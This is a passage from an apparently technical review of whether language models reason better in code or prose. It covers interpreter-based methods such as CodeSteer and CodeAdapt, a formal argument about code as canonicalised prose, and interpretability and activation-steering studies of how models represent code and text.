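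The extra computation is a bigger problem for the claim that CodeSteer's gain comes from choosing well between text and code. CodeSteer used about eight times as many GPT-4o tokens as asking GPT-4o the question directly. The most informative comparison is with a Llama model of the same size, trained on the same tasks and the same amount of data, that chose between text and code once and gave no further guidance. It achieved about three quarters of CodeSteer's improvement with hardly any extra GPT-4o tokens. So the initial choice matters a lot, and the later rounds add the rest of the improvement but use many more tokens.

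Part of that remainder comes from checking answers rather than from choosing a mode. Without the self-answer checker, CodeSteer's overall score dropped from 86.4 to 75.0. On the unseen tasks it dropped to 64.2, about the same as always using code. But the checkers are not enough by themselves. With an untrained GPT-4o as the guide, plus hints and both checkers, the score was 74.8. That version used a quarter as many tokens as CodeSteer, so the effect of training is hard to separate from the effect of using more tokens.

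Chen and colleagues reply that R1 used more tokens than CodeSteer and scored lower, and that CodeSteer was slightly faster than o1, taking 64 seconds per question to o1's 71. These results answer the complaint that CodeSteer is wasteful compared with reasoning models, but they don't show how well GPT-4o could do with an interpreter, as many tokens as CodeSteer and no trained guide.

### One model that makes the choice itself

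In *R1-Code-Interpreter*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) removed the separate guide. They trained Qwen2.5 models of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters to reason in text and write Python when it seemed useful. Software runs each finished block of code and adds the output to the conversation, and the model then continues. The model can do this up to eight times per problem.

In one example, a Blocksworld puzzle, the trained model first wrote a depth-first search, which follows one line of moves as far as it can before backing up. The program ran out of time after 60 seconds. The model then switched to A*, a search method that tries promising moves first, and found a plan. It wrote another program to check the plan before answering.

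The researchers collected 144 tasks, trained on 107 and tested on the other 37, which are a different set from SymBench's 37. They first used supervised fine-tuning on 6,500 correct solutions by GPT-4o, then reinforcement learning. For each problem, the model wrote five solutions, and training made those that scored above the group's average more likely. A correct answer earned 1 point, with adjustments of 0.1 for format and for taking too many turns. The model got no reward for choosing code or for choosing text.

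With this method, the model learns nothing from a problem when all five solutions are right or all are wrong, because none is better than the average. That happened often with over a hundred tasks of very different difficulty. The researchers therefore sampled 20 answers to each problem before training, using text, code and mixtures of the two, and calculated each problem's "improvement potential" as 4p(1 − p), where p is the share of correct answers. A problem has a potential of 1 if 10 of its 20 answers are correct, and 0.19 if only one is. They trained the model on the high-potential problems first and added the others in stages.

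| Qwen2.5-14B | Accuracy on 37 test tasks (%) |
|---|---|
| Text only | 44.1 |
| Code only | 47.0 |
| Free choice with an interpreter, no training | 44.4 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 60.1 |
| After ordinary reinforcement learning as well | 63.6 |
| After staged reinforcement learning instead | 72.4 |

Access to the interpreter barely improved the model's results until the model had learned to use it. The final model slightly outperformed GPT-4o with OpenAI's Code Interpreter, which scored 70.9%.

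Training on these kinds of problems could have improved the model regardless of what it learned about code. To test this, the researchers used supervised fine-tuning to train 7-billion-parameter models on the same number of GPT-4o solutions, written either only in text or only in code. Both improved less than the model that could mix the two, especially on the test tasks. No text-only model went through the staged reinforcement learning, however, so the 28-point gain does not measure how much switching adds. Qwen3-14B, a newer model of the same size, scored 62.4% using only text.

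Overlap between training and test tasks is less of a worry here than with CodeSteer. The 14-billion-parameter model also improved on two sets of problems that were not among the 144 tasks, from 30% to 42% on AIME, an American mathematics competition, and from 40.1% to 50.2% on graduate-level science questions. When the researchers left one of their three task collections out of training, the model did about as well on it as when it trained on all three.

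Training can also target how well a model formalizes a problem. *SAT-RL* (2026) trains a model to mix prose with calls to symbolic solvers, and randomly assigns one of five solvers to each problem. Part of the reward depends on how closely the model's last formula matches a correct one. This discourages the model from mistranslating the problem into code, which a reward for using the solver would not do on its own.

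### Two worked examples instead of training

CodeAdapt gets some of the same benefits without changing any weights. It gives a model a Python interpreter, up to ten turns, and two worked examples that the model produced itself (Zhang, Colas and colleagues, 2025, *Code-Enabled Language Models Can Outperform Reasoning Models on Diverse Tasks*).

To find the examples, the model attempts five practice problems six times each. It then uses each problem's three best solutions, one at a time, as an example while attempting the other four problems. This takes 30 + 60 = 90 attempts per task. The two solutions that help most on other problems go into the prompt. A correct solution that relied on luck or on a quirk of its own problem should do badly in this test.

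Zhang and colleagues compared four ordinary models with reasoning models from the same families, which had extra reinforcement learning to produce long textual reasoning. These are averages over the four pairs, with the three formal tasks shown separately:

| Score (%) | Countdown | AIME | Zebra puzzles | All eight tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model, text | 39.7 | 35.0 | 51.2 | 46.6 |
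| Ordinary model, interpreter only | 31.3 | 47.9 | 54.5 | 48.3 |
| Ordinary model, CodeAdapt | 89.5 | 48.8 | 72.7 | 66.5 |
| Reasoning model, text | 81.6 | 71.8 | 72.8 | 61.9 |

CodeAdapt's overall lead comes mostly from following detailed instructions and from language tasks such as correcting typos. On formal problems, it won on Countdown (similar to Game 24 but harder, with ten numbers), tied on Zebra logic puzzles and lost badly on AIME. DeepSeek V3 with CodeAdapt beat the reasoning model R1 overall but lost to it on all three formal tasks.

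The DeepSeek results on Countdown show how much a model's score depends on how it uses code. V3 scored 22.1% in text, 12.6% with an interpreter, and 71.6% with the same weights and interpreter plus two examples.

To check whether the examples alone explained CodeAdapt's gain, Zhang and colleagues gave V3 text-only examples chosen in the same way. V3's average over the eight tasks rose from 44.7 to 50.1, compared with 70.1 for CodeAdapt. This comparison keeps the model and the selection procedure fixed, but removes the code, the execution and the repeated turns together. Execution probably matters most on algorithmic problems. In *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?*, Tong, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured a gain of 31.6 points over textual reasoning when a program was run, and almost none when the model only simulated running it.

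CodeAdapt used 10% to 81% fewer output tokens than the reasoning models, so extra computation can't explain its results against them. It also adapted its use of code to the task without any rule for when to write code. Gemini 2.0 Flash relied mainly on code in about 80% of its Zebra solutions but rarely used it for reading comprehension.

### What successful solutions have in common

Models that do well with an interpreter also tend to check and revise their work. *Exploring Extrinsic and Intrinsic Properties for Effective Reasoning with Code Interpreter* (Payoungkhamdee, Laosaengpha and colleagues, 2026) compared three models on SymBench and used another language model to label their solutions. Qwen3-8B, the most accurate at 66.5%, verified results, set subgoals and worked backwards from the goal in at least 96% of its answers. It abandoned a failed approach and tried another in 44% of its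 answers, compared with 9% for Qwen2.5-7B and 7% for Llama 3.1-8B, which scored 36.2% and 10.3% on accuracy. The three models differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't establish that these habits cause the higher accuracy.

Two interventions tested this more directly and had modest results. In the first, the researchers kept a model reasoning by replacing its end-of-reasoning marker with a word common in good solutions. When they added "let" twice, Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 20.0% to 23.2% on optimisation and from 28.9% to 30.1% on mathematics, but fell slightly on spatial reasoning and search. Adding "wait" didn't improve accuracy in any of the six categories. The smaller Qwen3-4B mostly got worse whichever word they used.

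In the second, they rewrote training examples to include more verification, backtracking, subgoals and backward reasoning. After reinforcement learning, average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks rose from 44.7% to 49.5% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 51.6% to 52.8% for its coding version, but fell from 74.0% to 65.6% for Qwen3-8B. Checking and backtracking look useful for models that lack them, but Qwen3-8B already had most of the four habits, so it may have had little to learn from the new examples. Payoungkhamdee and colleagues suspect that the examples also made its reasoning too short.

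### Why good switching is not evidence for an axis

None of these methods locates a direction in hidden states. CodeSteer guides GPT-4o entirely through text, so the same guide model could also be used with Claude and Mistral models, whose internals differ. CodeAdapt changes only the prompt. R1-Code-Interpreter changes the weights, but its reward depends almost entirely on the final answer and doesn't constrain how the model represents the choice between text and code.

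A trained model that switches well between code and text must represent the choice somehow. But it could have learned many separate rules, such as using code for Sudoku and text for questions about dates, with no common direction behind them. A direction that separates "code" from "text" is almost guaranteed to exist just before the model writes its first word, because the final step scores each possible token by a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state. That direction may indicate only which word comes next, not how the model will reason.

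Researchers could use the published CodeSteer and R1-Code-Interpreter models to test whether a direction in the hidden states controls the choice between code and prose. They could record hidden states shortly before the model commits to either, train a probe on some tasks, and check whether it predicts the choice on others. They could then push the hidden states along the probe's direction and compare the effects on the choice and on accuracy with those of random pushes. Other experiments have predicted a model's need for a tool from its hidden states, but good scores on SymBench can't replace that kind of evidence.

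On SymBench, the instruction to always use code scored 69.6, while a single trained choice between text and code scored 77.9. Adding the same steering vector to every problem is more like the instruction. The results therefore suggest that, to close the gap, a steering method would also need a rule for when to push the model towards code and when to leave it alone.

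## Code as a format for reasoning when nothing is executed

Without an interpreter, steering a model towards code can gain only what the format of code contributes by itself.

In an early experiment, reasoning in code appeared to reduce accuracy when the code wasn't executed. In *PAL* (2022), OpenAI's model Codex solved 65.6% of the GSM8K mathematics problems by reasoning in prose, and 72.0% by writing Python for an interpreter to run. When Codex had to write the Python and also work out the answer itself, it solved only 23.2%.

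Models simulate code somewhat better when they write down intermediate values. *Chain of Code* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2023) tested another OpenAI model on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 23 difficult tasks. The model scored 57% when it simulated its own programs and gave only the final result, 63% when it also tracked the programs' variables, and 72% when it reasoned in prose instead. The best method, which scored 84%, used Python to run every line it could and had the model fill in results for lines such as `is_sarcastic(sentence)`, which no interpreter can evaluate.

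### Rules rewritten as code

Code can help without an interpreter when a problem consists mostly of conditions. Puerto, Tutek and colleagues (2024), in *Code Prompting Elicits Conditional Reasoning Abilities in Text+Code LLMs*, used questions such as whether someone qualifies for a benefit under a set of written rules. A model translated the question and the rules into simple code, then read that code and answered in ordinary language. Each original sentence stayed in the code as a comment. An invented rule would look like this:

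```python
# Tenants over 65 who live alone can claim the discount.
if tenant_over_65 and lives_alone:
    can_claim_discount = True
```

The researchers compared this with giving the same model the original text. These are F1 scores, which run from 0 to 100 and penalise both missed and wrong answers:

| Test set (text → code) | GPT-3.5 | Mixtral 8x7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConditionalQA (public policy) | 58.7 → 60.6 | 48.2 → 44.7 | 35.7 → 33.3 |
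| ShARC (government rules) | 63.0 → 55.0 | 53.8 → 59.1 | 43.6 → 49.9 |
| BoardgameQA, one step | 51.2 → 58.7 | 56.4 → 53.3 | 47.4 → 53.8 |
| BoardgameQA, two steps | 37.4 → 55.6 | 39.6 → 47.4 | 48.8 → 51.3 |
| BoardgameQA, three steps | 27.8 → 50.3 | 30.2 → 44.7 | 47.9 → 48.8 |

Puerto and colleagues attribute the gains partly to better tracking of variables. To test this, they stopped GPT-3.5 after each reasoning step and asked it about facts in the problem. On questions it went on to answer correctly, it got 39% to 71% of these checks wrong with text prompts and 4% to 15% wrong with code prompts, depending on the dataset. However, the code often included the value of a variable explicitly, so GPT-3.5 may only have had to look it up.

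Better tracking also doesn't extend to Mixtral as an explanation. On the two- and three-step BoardgameQA questions, where code helped Mixtral most, it made more tracking errors with code than with text. Puerto and colleagues consider the test unreliable when error rates are this high, so better tracking remains a plausible explanation only for GPT-3.5.

They also conclude that code syntax itself helps, because GPT-3.5 did worse when they turned the code back into plain English conditions. But on BoardgameQA the drop was only 1 to 5 points, while the original text scored 15 to 22 points below code on the same development questions. The plain English version kept at least three quarters of the gain. These figures are rough, since each variant ran only once and some text scores varied a lot between runs, but they suggest that most of the benefit came from restating the rules clearly. On ConditionalQA,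 however, the restated English did worse than the original text.

The code's content mattered as well as its layout. Replacing variable names with placeholders lowered GPT-3.5's scores by 2 to 7 points, and using code from a different problem lowered them by 3 to 10. Deleting the comments, which contained the original text, lowered them by 5 to 17 points, so the code worked best as an addition to the prose.

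### What models learn from code

Training on code could also improve a model's reasoning when it later answers in prose. In *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs*, Waheed, Wu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on 120,000 coding exercises in ten programming languages, on 120,000 prose exercises, or on an equal mixture. Across 14 base models, training on code or the mixture gave the best result on 64% of language tasks and 86% of mathematics and code-understanding tasks.

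The comparison had four options, including no fine-tuning, so any two of them would together win half the time by chance, which makes 64% a modest result. The prose exercises also came from a different collection and asked different questions, so format wasn't the only difference.

The more informative experiments kept the exercises the same and changed the code in 13 ways. Some changes were mechanical, such as deleting whitespace or renaming variables. For others, GPT-4o-mini rewrote each program as pseudocode, as a flowchart or as numbered steps in English. Waheed and colleagues report that disrupting the code's structure generally hurt more than changing names, keywords or comments. However, their "structural" group includes pseudocode and flowcharts, which often matched or beat real code except when the task was to write programs. The numbered English steps generally did worst. Even nonsensical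 comments did fairly little harm.

The English steps and the original programs are close to a matched pair of text and code, although GPT-4o-mini may have dropped details when it rewrote the programs. If explicit structure is what helps, a steering vector computed from Python solutions would mix that structure with a lot of syntax that doesn't contribute to reasoning. The code was in the training data, so the experiments don't show that writing code-like reasoning at test time helps.

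### The same program, simulated and run

Tong and colleagues measured format and execution separately on 40 algorithmic tasks, including arithmetic, sorting and route planning. Six models attempted 1,113 problems in three ways:

| Method | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Reason in prose | 17.2 |
| Write a program and simulate it in text | 17.4 |
| Run the same program in Python | 48.8 |

Prose and simulated code scored almost the same on average (the 95% confidence interval for the difference is −0.3 to +0.6 points). Every method scored zero on ten of the tasks. Some of these involve sorting, which is easy to program, so a mismatch in answer formats is a likelier cause than difficulty. The ten tasks lower every method's average but can't explain why prose and simulated code scored so similarly.

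Because the second and third methods used the same programs, the researchers could break down the interpreter's lead:

lead = P(program right, simulation wrong) − P(program wrong, simulation right) = 33.1 − 1.6 = 31.5 points.

The programs gave the right answer 48.8% of the time. The models got the output wrong for about two thirds of these correct programs, and they almost never reached the right answer when the program was faulty.

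Results for newer models are less clear. On a subset of 350 problems, GPT-5.4 scored 42.6% in prose, 41.4% with simulated code and 54.0% with Python. Claude Opus 4.6's scores are hard to compare because many answers are missing. Of its 330 prose answers, 52.7% were correct, compared with 73.4% of its 158 answers with simulated code. If every missing answer counted as wrong, prose would lead by about 50% to 33%.

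A model might still reason better after seeing a working program. Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026), in *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, tested this with a hidden logical formula. The model must find the formula's next term from the terms found so far and 32 rows of data. It first has to remove the combined effect of the earlier terms from every row, and a single mistake can flip a row's result.

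Two Qwen3 reasoning models could use an interpreter to work on a formula with 31 known terms. The researchers then left a successful program and its output in the conversation, switched off execution and asked for the next term. Accuracy was between 0% and 0.4%, no better than guessing, and three chances to revise didn't help. Larger models reach the same limit when there are more known terms. With 127 known terms, Opus 4.8 and Sol 5.6 each solved 3 of 100 problems without tools. With code execution, they solved 49 and 50 out of 50, respectively.

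This task is close to a worst case for changing the format alone, because nearly all its difficulty lies in long, exact computation. *Code Simulation Challenges for Large Language Models* (La Malfa, Weinhuber and colleagues, 2024) had already found that a routine's computational complexity affects how well a model can simulate it. A clearer statement of the rules can help a lot with the BoardgameQA questions because they need only a few steps, but it can't shorten a calculation with thousands of steps.

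Training can make simulation more reliable. In *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* (2026), models learned to simulate programs step by step from explanations based on real runs. When they used this skill to choose among their own candidate programs, correctness improved by up to 5.5%.

### A theory of code as tidier prose

Tong and colleagues offer a theory of why changing the format made so little difference. A program and a prose explanation of the same method must contain the same essential content, but prose allows more ways to word it. Tong and colleagues therefore model code as prose with some of the irrelevant variation removed, a process called canonicalisation.

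The theory divides a solution into a core B, which determines the answer, and a surface U, which covers wording, names and layout. Both are vectors. The subscripts C and N stand for code and natural language, and Y is the correct answer, treated as a number. The assumptions are:

1. Code and prose contain the same core B.
2. Prose has all the surface variation of code plus an extra amount η, so U_N = U_C + η.
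3. Apart from random noise ε, the answer is a weighted sum of the numbers in the core: Y = θᵀB + ε.
4. The surface gives no clue to the answer. For any given core, U_C averages zero. For any given core and code surface, η averages zero. The noise ε averages zero whatever the values of B, U_C and η.
5. The reader of the solution also predicts with a weighted sum, aᵀB + vᵀU. The comparison uses the same weights a and v for both formats and measures average squared error.

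The reader's prediction minus the correct answer is

(a − θ)ᵀB + vᵀU − ε.

Squaring this produces products of the surface with the core and with the noise. By assumption 4 these products average zero, which leaves

error = (error from the core and noise) + E[(vᵀU)²],

where E means the average. The first part is the same for both formats because they share a core. For prose, the second part splits again, since U_C and η are uncorrelated:

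E[(vᵀU_N)²] = E[(vᵀU_C)²] + E[(vᵀη)²].

Subtracting the error for prose from the error for code gives

error_C − error_N = −E[(vᵀη)²] ≤ 0.

Code is therefore never worse than prose, whatever weights the reader uses. For example, if the surface is a single number with variance 1 in code and 4 in prose, and the reader gives it a weight of 0.5, it adds 0.25 to the error for code and 1 for prose.

The result depends on Assumption 2, which already specifies which format has more irrelevant variation. But code has brackets, type declarations and import statements that prose lacks. If code had all the variation of prose plus these extras, then U_C = U_N + η, and the same algebra would prove that prose is never worse. Tong and colleagues defend their version with intuition and research on the regularity of software, but they don't measure the variation directly.

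The advantage also disappears for a reader that ignores the surface. With a = θ and v = 0, the error is the same for code and prose. A reader that learns from examples may get no advantage either, because more variable wording also teaches it to rely less on wording. In ordinary least squares regression with normally distributed data, these effects cancel exactly. The expected extra error is

σ²p / (n − p − 1),

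where σ² is the variance of the noise, p is the number of coordinates in B and U together, and n is the number of training examples. Tong and colleagues use this formula to show that irrelevant coordinates make learning harder. But p is the same for code and prose, so the formula gives neither format an advantage.

### Where the theory would fail

Translating prose into code can lose information, which violates assumption 1. Suppose the answer is B₁ + B₂ plus noise, where B₁ and B₂ are independent, each with variance 1. If the code leaves out B₂, the best reader of the code has an average squared error 1 higher than the best reader of the prose. GPT-4o made this kind of mistake in the 2024 comparison, when its program for a date question left out the 176 days that had passed.

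Among the failed program runs that Tong and colleagues classified, 70% finished normally but returned a wrong answer. *DuET* (2026), a method for predicting a correct program's output, lets the model reason from pseudocode to avoid errors in writing the final code.

To test whether programs lose information contained in prose reasoning, Tong and colleagues translated programs back into prose and gave the result to models as reasoning. Across three models, they found no significant difference between the translated and original prose. But for Claude Haiku 4.5, the original prose raised accuracy from 39.0% to 56.5%, while the translated version raised it only to 52.0%. In a smaller test, the translated version scored 6 to 13 points lower than the original. The gap generally shrank as the translator saw more worked examples, so at least part of the loss probably came from translating the programs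 back into prose.

Assumption 4 fails if surface details help the model reading the code. Meaningful variable names seem to help a language model connect a program to the problem, although the theory treats names as irrelevant and Python ignores their meaning. In *PAL*, removing comments and replacing names with random characters lowered accuracy below that of prose reasoning, even though an interpreter ran the programs. GPT-3.5 also did worse with placeholder names.

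Assumption 5 is doubtful for a model that handles prose better than code. Llama 2, which had weak coding skills, scored lower with code prompts on all four datasets that Puerto and colleagues tried, dropping from 46.2 to 24.7 on ShARC. Steering such a model towards code could reduce its accuracy even if the code preserved everything in the prose.

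## What code and ordinary language share inside a model

A steering vector for code might change only the notation a model writes in, or it might also change how the model works out an answer. Which is more likely depends on how much the model's processing of code overlaps with its processing of prose.

### English words in the middle of a program

*The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a language model converts inputs as different as English, Chinese, arithmetic and code into shared representations in its middle layers. Inputs with similar meanings end up close together there, and the last layers turn the result into whatever form the output needs. The term comes from neuroscience, where a semantic hub is a brain region thought to combine information from the different senses.

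To examine the middle layers, they used the logit lens, which applies the model's final scoring step to a hidden state from an earlier layer. This shows roughly which word the state is closest to.

One experiment examined Llama-2's internal states as it processed 974 short Python programs. After a comma in a list such as `[1.0, 2.0,`, the next token is usually another list item. In the middle layers, however, the word "and" scored higher on average across 6,923 commas than the token that came next, and also higher than "or" and "not". The correct Python token overtook "and" only in the final layers. The results for 540 function arguments were similar. In the early and middle layers, the states were closer to an argument's name, such as "end", than to the expression the program used for it.

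Arithmetic gave similar results. The hidden states for "5+3" and "two plus six" were more alike than those for expressions with different values, although these two expressions have no numbers in common.

The tests on code covered only single words. Wu and colleagues found that whole functions and their descriptions often correspond too loosely to produce similar hidden states. Diera, Galke Poech and Tichy (2026), in *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models*, tested whole programs with three code models. They used the hidden states for English descriptions of 100 programming problems to search for the matching programs, after aligning both with the states for a third programming language. With Ruby, the best choice, the mean reciprocal rank was 0.14, compared with about 0.05 for a random order and 1 if the right program always came first. The match is therefore better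 than chance but weak, though averaging the states over all the tokens of a program may have made it look weaker than it is.

### Changing Python with English words

Wu and colleagues also tested whether these states affect what the model writes. In Python, `range(10)` and `range(0, 10)` produce the same numbers, but only the second includes the starting point explicitly. The model's final step scores each word in its vocabulary using that word's output vector. The researchers subtracted the output vector for "end" from the one for "start" and added the difference to the hidden state at the opening bracket in layer 17. At the strength that worked best, this changed `range(end)` to `range(0, end)` in 67% of 159 calls.

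In an arithmetic test, researchers gave Llama-2 and Llama-3 unfinished equations such as "4=1+". At the plus sign, they added a vector meant to make the next number one smaller, so that the model would write "2" instead of "3". They counted a success only if the model then added "+1" to keep the equation true. The success rate reached over 90% on 846 equations.

A random vector would be unlikely to cause such specific changes, although the researchers didn't test this and compared the edits only with unedited models. Neither result shows that the edit changed the model's reasoning. The two versions of `range` do the same thing, so that edit affected only how the model wrote the call. In the arithmetic test, the vector had to change only one token. Once the model had written "4=1+2", it could have worked out the missing "+1" from its own output.

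### Where code and prose differ

*How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (Kargaran, Liu and colleagues, 2025) extended the logit-lens test to translation between seven programming languages. In CodeLlama 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, English words and programming keywords began to score highly about halfway through the layers, at first above the correct next token and then, near the end, below it. Keywords such as `if`, `while` and `return` are also English words, which makes this less clear evidence for a hub based on English.

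They also looked for neurons, individual units in the feed-forward steps, that were active mainly for one or two languages. Most were in the lowest layers, with a smaller group about three quarters of the way up. Neurons exclusive to one programming language were mostly in the top three layers, where the model chooses its output. Switching off the English-specific neurons made the models worse at predicting English but hardly any worse at predicting code. The English text came from Wikipedia, so some of these neurons may respond to encyclopedia articles rather than to prose in general. The method failed to isolate neurons for some languages, including Java and C#, whose hidden states closely resemble those of other programming languages.

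*Parallel-SFT* (2026) compared representations of equivalent programs in different programming languages and found them most alike in the intermediate layers and less alike in the layers at either end. The early layers seem to deal mostly with the form of the input and the last ones with the form of the output, while more of the processing in between is shared across languages.

Similarity is hard to measure, though. Diera and colleagues found that even two unrelated programs had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.74 at every layer of every model they tested. In Qwen2.5-Coder, a programming language's similarity to English also correlated strongly with the length of its programs, as high as 0.96 in some layers. After the researchers subtracted the average state and compared only programs of similar length, Ruby, Kotlin, Python and JavaScript were closest to English, and Java, C, C++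 and Go were farthest. Shared words don't explain this order, since Java had the most tokens in common with the English descriptions.

A code-text axis may not have a single "code" end. A vector computed from Python solutions could point in a somewhat different direction from one computed from C++ solutions, and either could partly represent length.

### Directions for a language or a library

Rahman, Guha and Menon (2026), in *Steering Code LLMs with Activation Directions for Language and Library Control*, looked for directions that control which programming language or library a model uses. They tested CodeGemma-7B, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and Llama 3.1-8B on five pairs:

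- Python and C++
- PyTorch and TensorFlow, for machine learning
- NumPy and CuPy, for numerical computing
- Matplotlib and Seaborn, for charts
- STL and Boost, two collections of C++ code

For each pair, they computed a difference-in-means vector from prompts representing one option and prompts representing the other. They tried the vector at every layer on half of the prompts, kept the layer that produced the target most often, and tested it on the rest.

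Some test prompts mentioned neither option. Without steering, the models mostly chose common options such as Python and NumPy. Adding a steering vector shifted the choice in all three models, almost completely in CodeGemma and less consistently in Llama. Other prompts explicitly asked for the opposite of the steering target, but the models often chose the target anyway. Steering worked best towards common options, including Python, NumPy, PyTorch, TensorFlow and STL, and less well towards Boost, Seaborn and CuPy.

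Some of this asymmetry is expected, because a model that already tends to use NumPy needs little or no steering to use it when the prompt is neutral. The results with conflicting prompts are harder to explain this way, but if a model often uses NumPy even when asked for CuPy, that would look like successful steering towards NumPy.

On the Matplotlib–Seaborn task, Rahman and colleagues raised the steering strength α from 1 to 4.5 in CodeGemma. The model used the target library more often, but beyond a moderate strength its programs became repetitive or incomplete.

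Another language model, Qwen3-32B, classified each output by the language or library it used. The researchers didn't measure whether the programs worked, so a program that loaded CuPy and then crashed would still count as a success. They also didn't report a control using random directions. The experiment is good evidence that a single vector can change the surface form of code, but it can't show whether the model programs equally well afterward.

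### Repairing predictions about types

A type annotation is a label, such as `int` or `str`, for the kind of value a variable holds. Python and TypeScript allow programmers to leave these labels out, and language models are good at filling them in. Lucchetti and Guha (2025), in *Understanding How CodeLLMs (Mis)Predict Types with Activation Steering*, started with programs for which a model predicted the right label. Without changing what the programs did, they then renamed variables or types, or removed other labels, until the model got it wrong. For example, renaming the variable `config` to `__tmp0` made a model predict `Repository` instead of the correct `dict`.

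The steering vector was the average hidden state on the original programs minus the average on the edited ones. It was added at five neighbouring layers while the model worked on other edited programs that it had got wrong. Across five models, steering corrected 50% to 60% of the TypeScript errors when the programs contained a mixture of edits, and up to 80% when the only edits were renamed types. Random vectors did much worse, and putting two worked examples in the prompt almost always helped less than steering.

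Vectors computed from Python worked nearly as well on TypeScript as TypeScript's own vectors, and vice versa. Lucchetti and Guha conclude that the models have a mechanism for predicting types that both languages share, and that unfamiliar names can keep it from activating. A less ambitious explanation is that the vectors partly represent how normal code looks, and so cancel the effect of the odd names. The original programs came from public code that the models had probably seen in training. This effect could also carry over between languages, since the researchers made the same kinds of edits in both.

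Steering was less effective when the wrong label was only vague, such as `any`, than when it broke the language's rules. The test sets contained only wrong predictions, so the scores leave out any correct ones that steering might have spoiled. Still, the vector improved answers in this case rather than only changing them.

A probing study suggests that models' information about types carries over between programming languages, though it depends partly on surface details such as variable names. *TypeProbe* (Gorgone and Carcassi, 2026) trained linear probes to identify eight types from Python code without annotations, then tested them on Java. The probes' accuracy, minus that of a control probe trained on random labels, was 73 points for SantaCoder and 47 for CodeLlama, out of a possible 87.5. Misleading variable names reduced these scores to 53 and 28. The study didn't test whether the models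 use this information when they write code.

### Separate edits for function, language and strategy

The most direct evidence that meaning and form can coexist comes from Christensen, Ray and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations*. They edited three properties of a program separately: what it computes (its function), its programming language, and its strategy, meaning whether it repeats steps in a loop or calls itself on smaller versions of the problem. Their hypothesis is that each property makes its own contribution to the model's internal state:

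state ≈ common part + function + language + strategy

Suppose the first number in a state represents the function and the second represents the language. A Java program that adds digits has the state (1, 5), and one that multiplies them has (3, 5). Subtracting the first state from the second gives (2, 0), a difference computed only from Java programs. Adding it to (1, 2), the state for adding digits in Python, gives (3, 2), the state for multiplying digits in Python. Real models don't reserve one number for each property, but the same arithmetic works if each property has its own direction.

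The researchers needed to find a place where the model stored the whole task. Every prompt described a program and ended with the same formatting instruction. After the model processed the prompt, the researchers blocked its access to the description, so it had to rely on what it had stored at the final instruction. They screened 26 models this way, and those best at programming could still write many correct programs.

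In three models, Gemma-4-31B, Gemma-4-26B-A4B and Qwen3.6-27B, the researchers edited the stored numbers that attention uses to look back at earlier tokens. In a fourth, RWKV-7, they edited the fixed-size memory it uses in place of those stored numbers. The tasks were simple operations on digits, and a program generated after an edit had to pass six tests. Edits specifying the function were generally almost as effective when computed only from other programming languages as when computed from the target language. A function edit and a language edit also worked together, even when the prompt specified neither the function nor the language. Changing the strategy at the same time was much harder.

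The researchers also checked whether the models had simply stored text. They showed a model an example program and asked it to write the same function again. Gemma-4-31B copied the example exactly in 39 of 40 trials. With the example hidden, it made no exact copies but still wrote 31 correct programs, so it had kept the computation without the wording. RWKV-7, by contrast, still copied the example exactly in 35 of 40 trials after the researchers transferred its stored state to a new prompt.

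Form and meaning were not completely separate. When the researchers applied a strategy edit from Haskell to a Java task, Gemma wrote valid Java with a Haskell-like structure. The program it wrote when asked for the same strategy in words did not have that structure. Some edits also depended on the starting point. Edits for changes such as "square the result" transferred to new functions and languages in 48 to 111 of 160 cases, depending on the model, while random or wrong edits succeeded in none. In Mistral-Small-3.2, edits at the final instruction mostly failed, perhaps because that model keeps the relevant information elsewhere.

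These results fit how the hidden states varied across layers. In the middle layers, differences between functions accounted for more of the variation than differences between languages. Language mattered more in earlier and later layers.

### What a code-minus-text vector leaves out

A common store of meaning creates a problem for steering that aims to change reasoning. Extending the additive formula from programs to whole solutions, suppose that the state for problem p in form m, where m is code or text, is roughly

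Z(p, m) = Z₀ + C(p) + S(m) + R(p, m).

Z₀ is common to all states, C is the content that both forms share, S is the effect of the form, and R is whatever depends on the particular combination. A difference-in-means vector computed from the same problems in both forms is then

v = S(code) − S(text) + average of [R(p, code) − R(p, text)].

C(p) drops out because it is the same in both averages. Matching the problems keeps their subject matter out of v, but it also removes everything the code and text solutions share. If the reasoning is part of what they share, adding v will change the notation but not the reasoning. The researchers who paired verbal and symbolic proofs instead looked for what the two versions share.

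The vector can contain a difference in reasoning if the two sets of solutions use different methods. On the seating puzzle, for example, the programs might try every order while the text solutions use rules to eliminate arrangements. That difference would remain in v, mixed with the difference in notation.

The strategy edits suggest a way to separate method from notation. Researchers could collect solutions that use exhaustive search and solutions that use elimination, each in both code and prose. Subtracting elimination from search within each form and averaging the two differences would give a vector for the method with most of the notation removed. They could then add this vector while the model writes prose and see whether accuracy improves. None of the experiments described here did this.

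Such a vector would still only choose a method. Christensen and colleagues used tasks that their models could already solve, and their edits selected which task the models carried out. Choosing the method could help when a model can use the right approach but doesn't, as when GPT-4o evaluated a single guess at Game 24 instead of writing a search. It would help less when a model has to carry out thousands of search steps in prose. Christensen and colleagues also ran their models without written reasoning, so it is still unknown whether an edit at the end of the prompt would affect the method after a long chain of thought.

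## Hundreds of orthogonal vectors that make a model write code

Jacob G-W (2024), in *I found >800 orthogonal "write code" steering vectors*, started with one vector that made a small model write code, then searched for others at right angles to it that did the same, and found hundreds. Comparing two sets of examples, as Rahman and colleagues did for programming languages, always produces a single vector, which can make it look as if the model has only one direction for the property.

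The model was Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat, whose hidden states have 2,048 numbers. With the original vector added at layer 8, it answered ordinary questions in Python, typically by defining a class, which is a template for a kind of object. Asked how to feed a cat, a model steered like this might write:

```python
class Cat:
    def __init__(self, name, food):
        self.name = name
        self.food = food
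```

This is code mode only in the sense that the output contains code. The program doesn't answer the question, and several of the samples Jacob G-W published have syntax errors and wouldn't run.

### How the search worked

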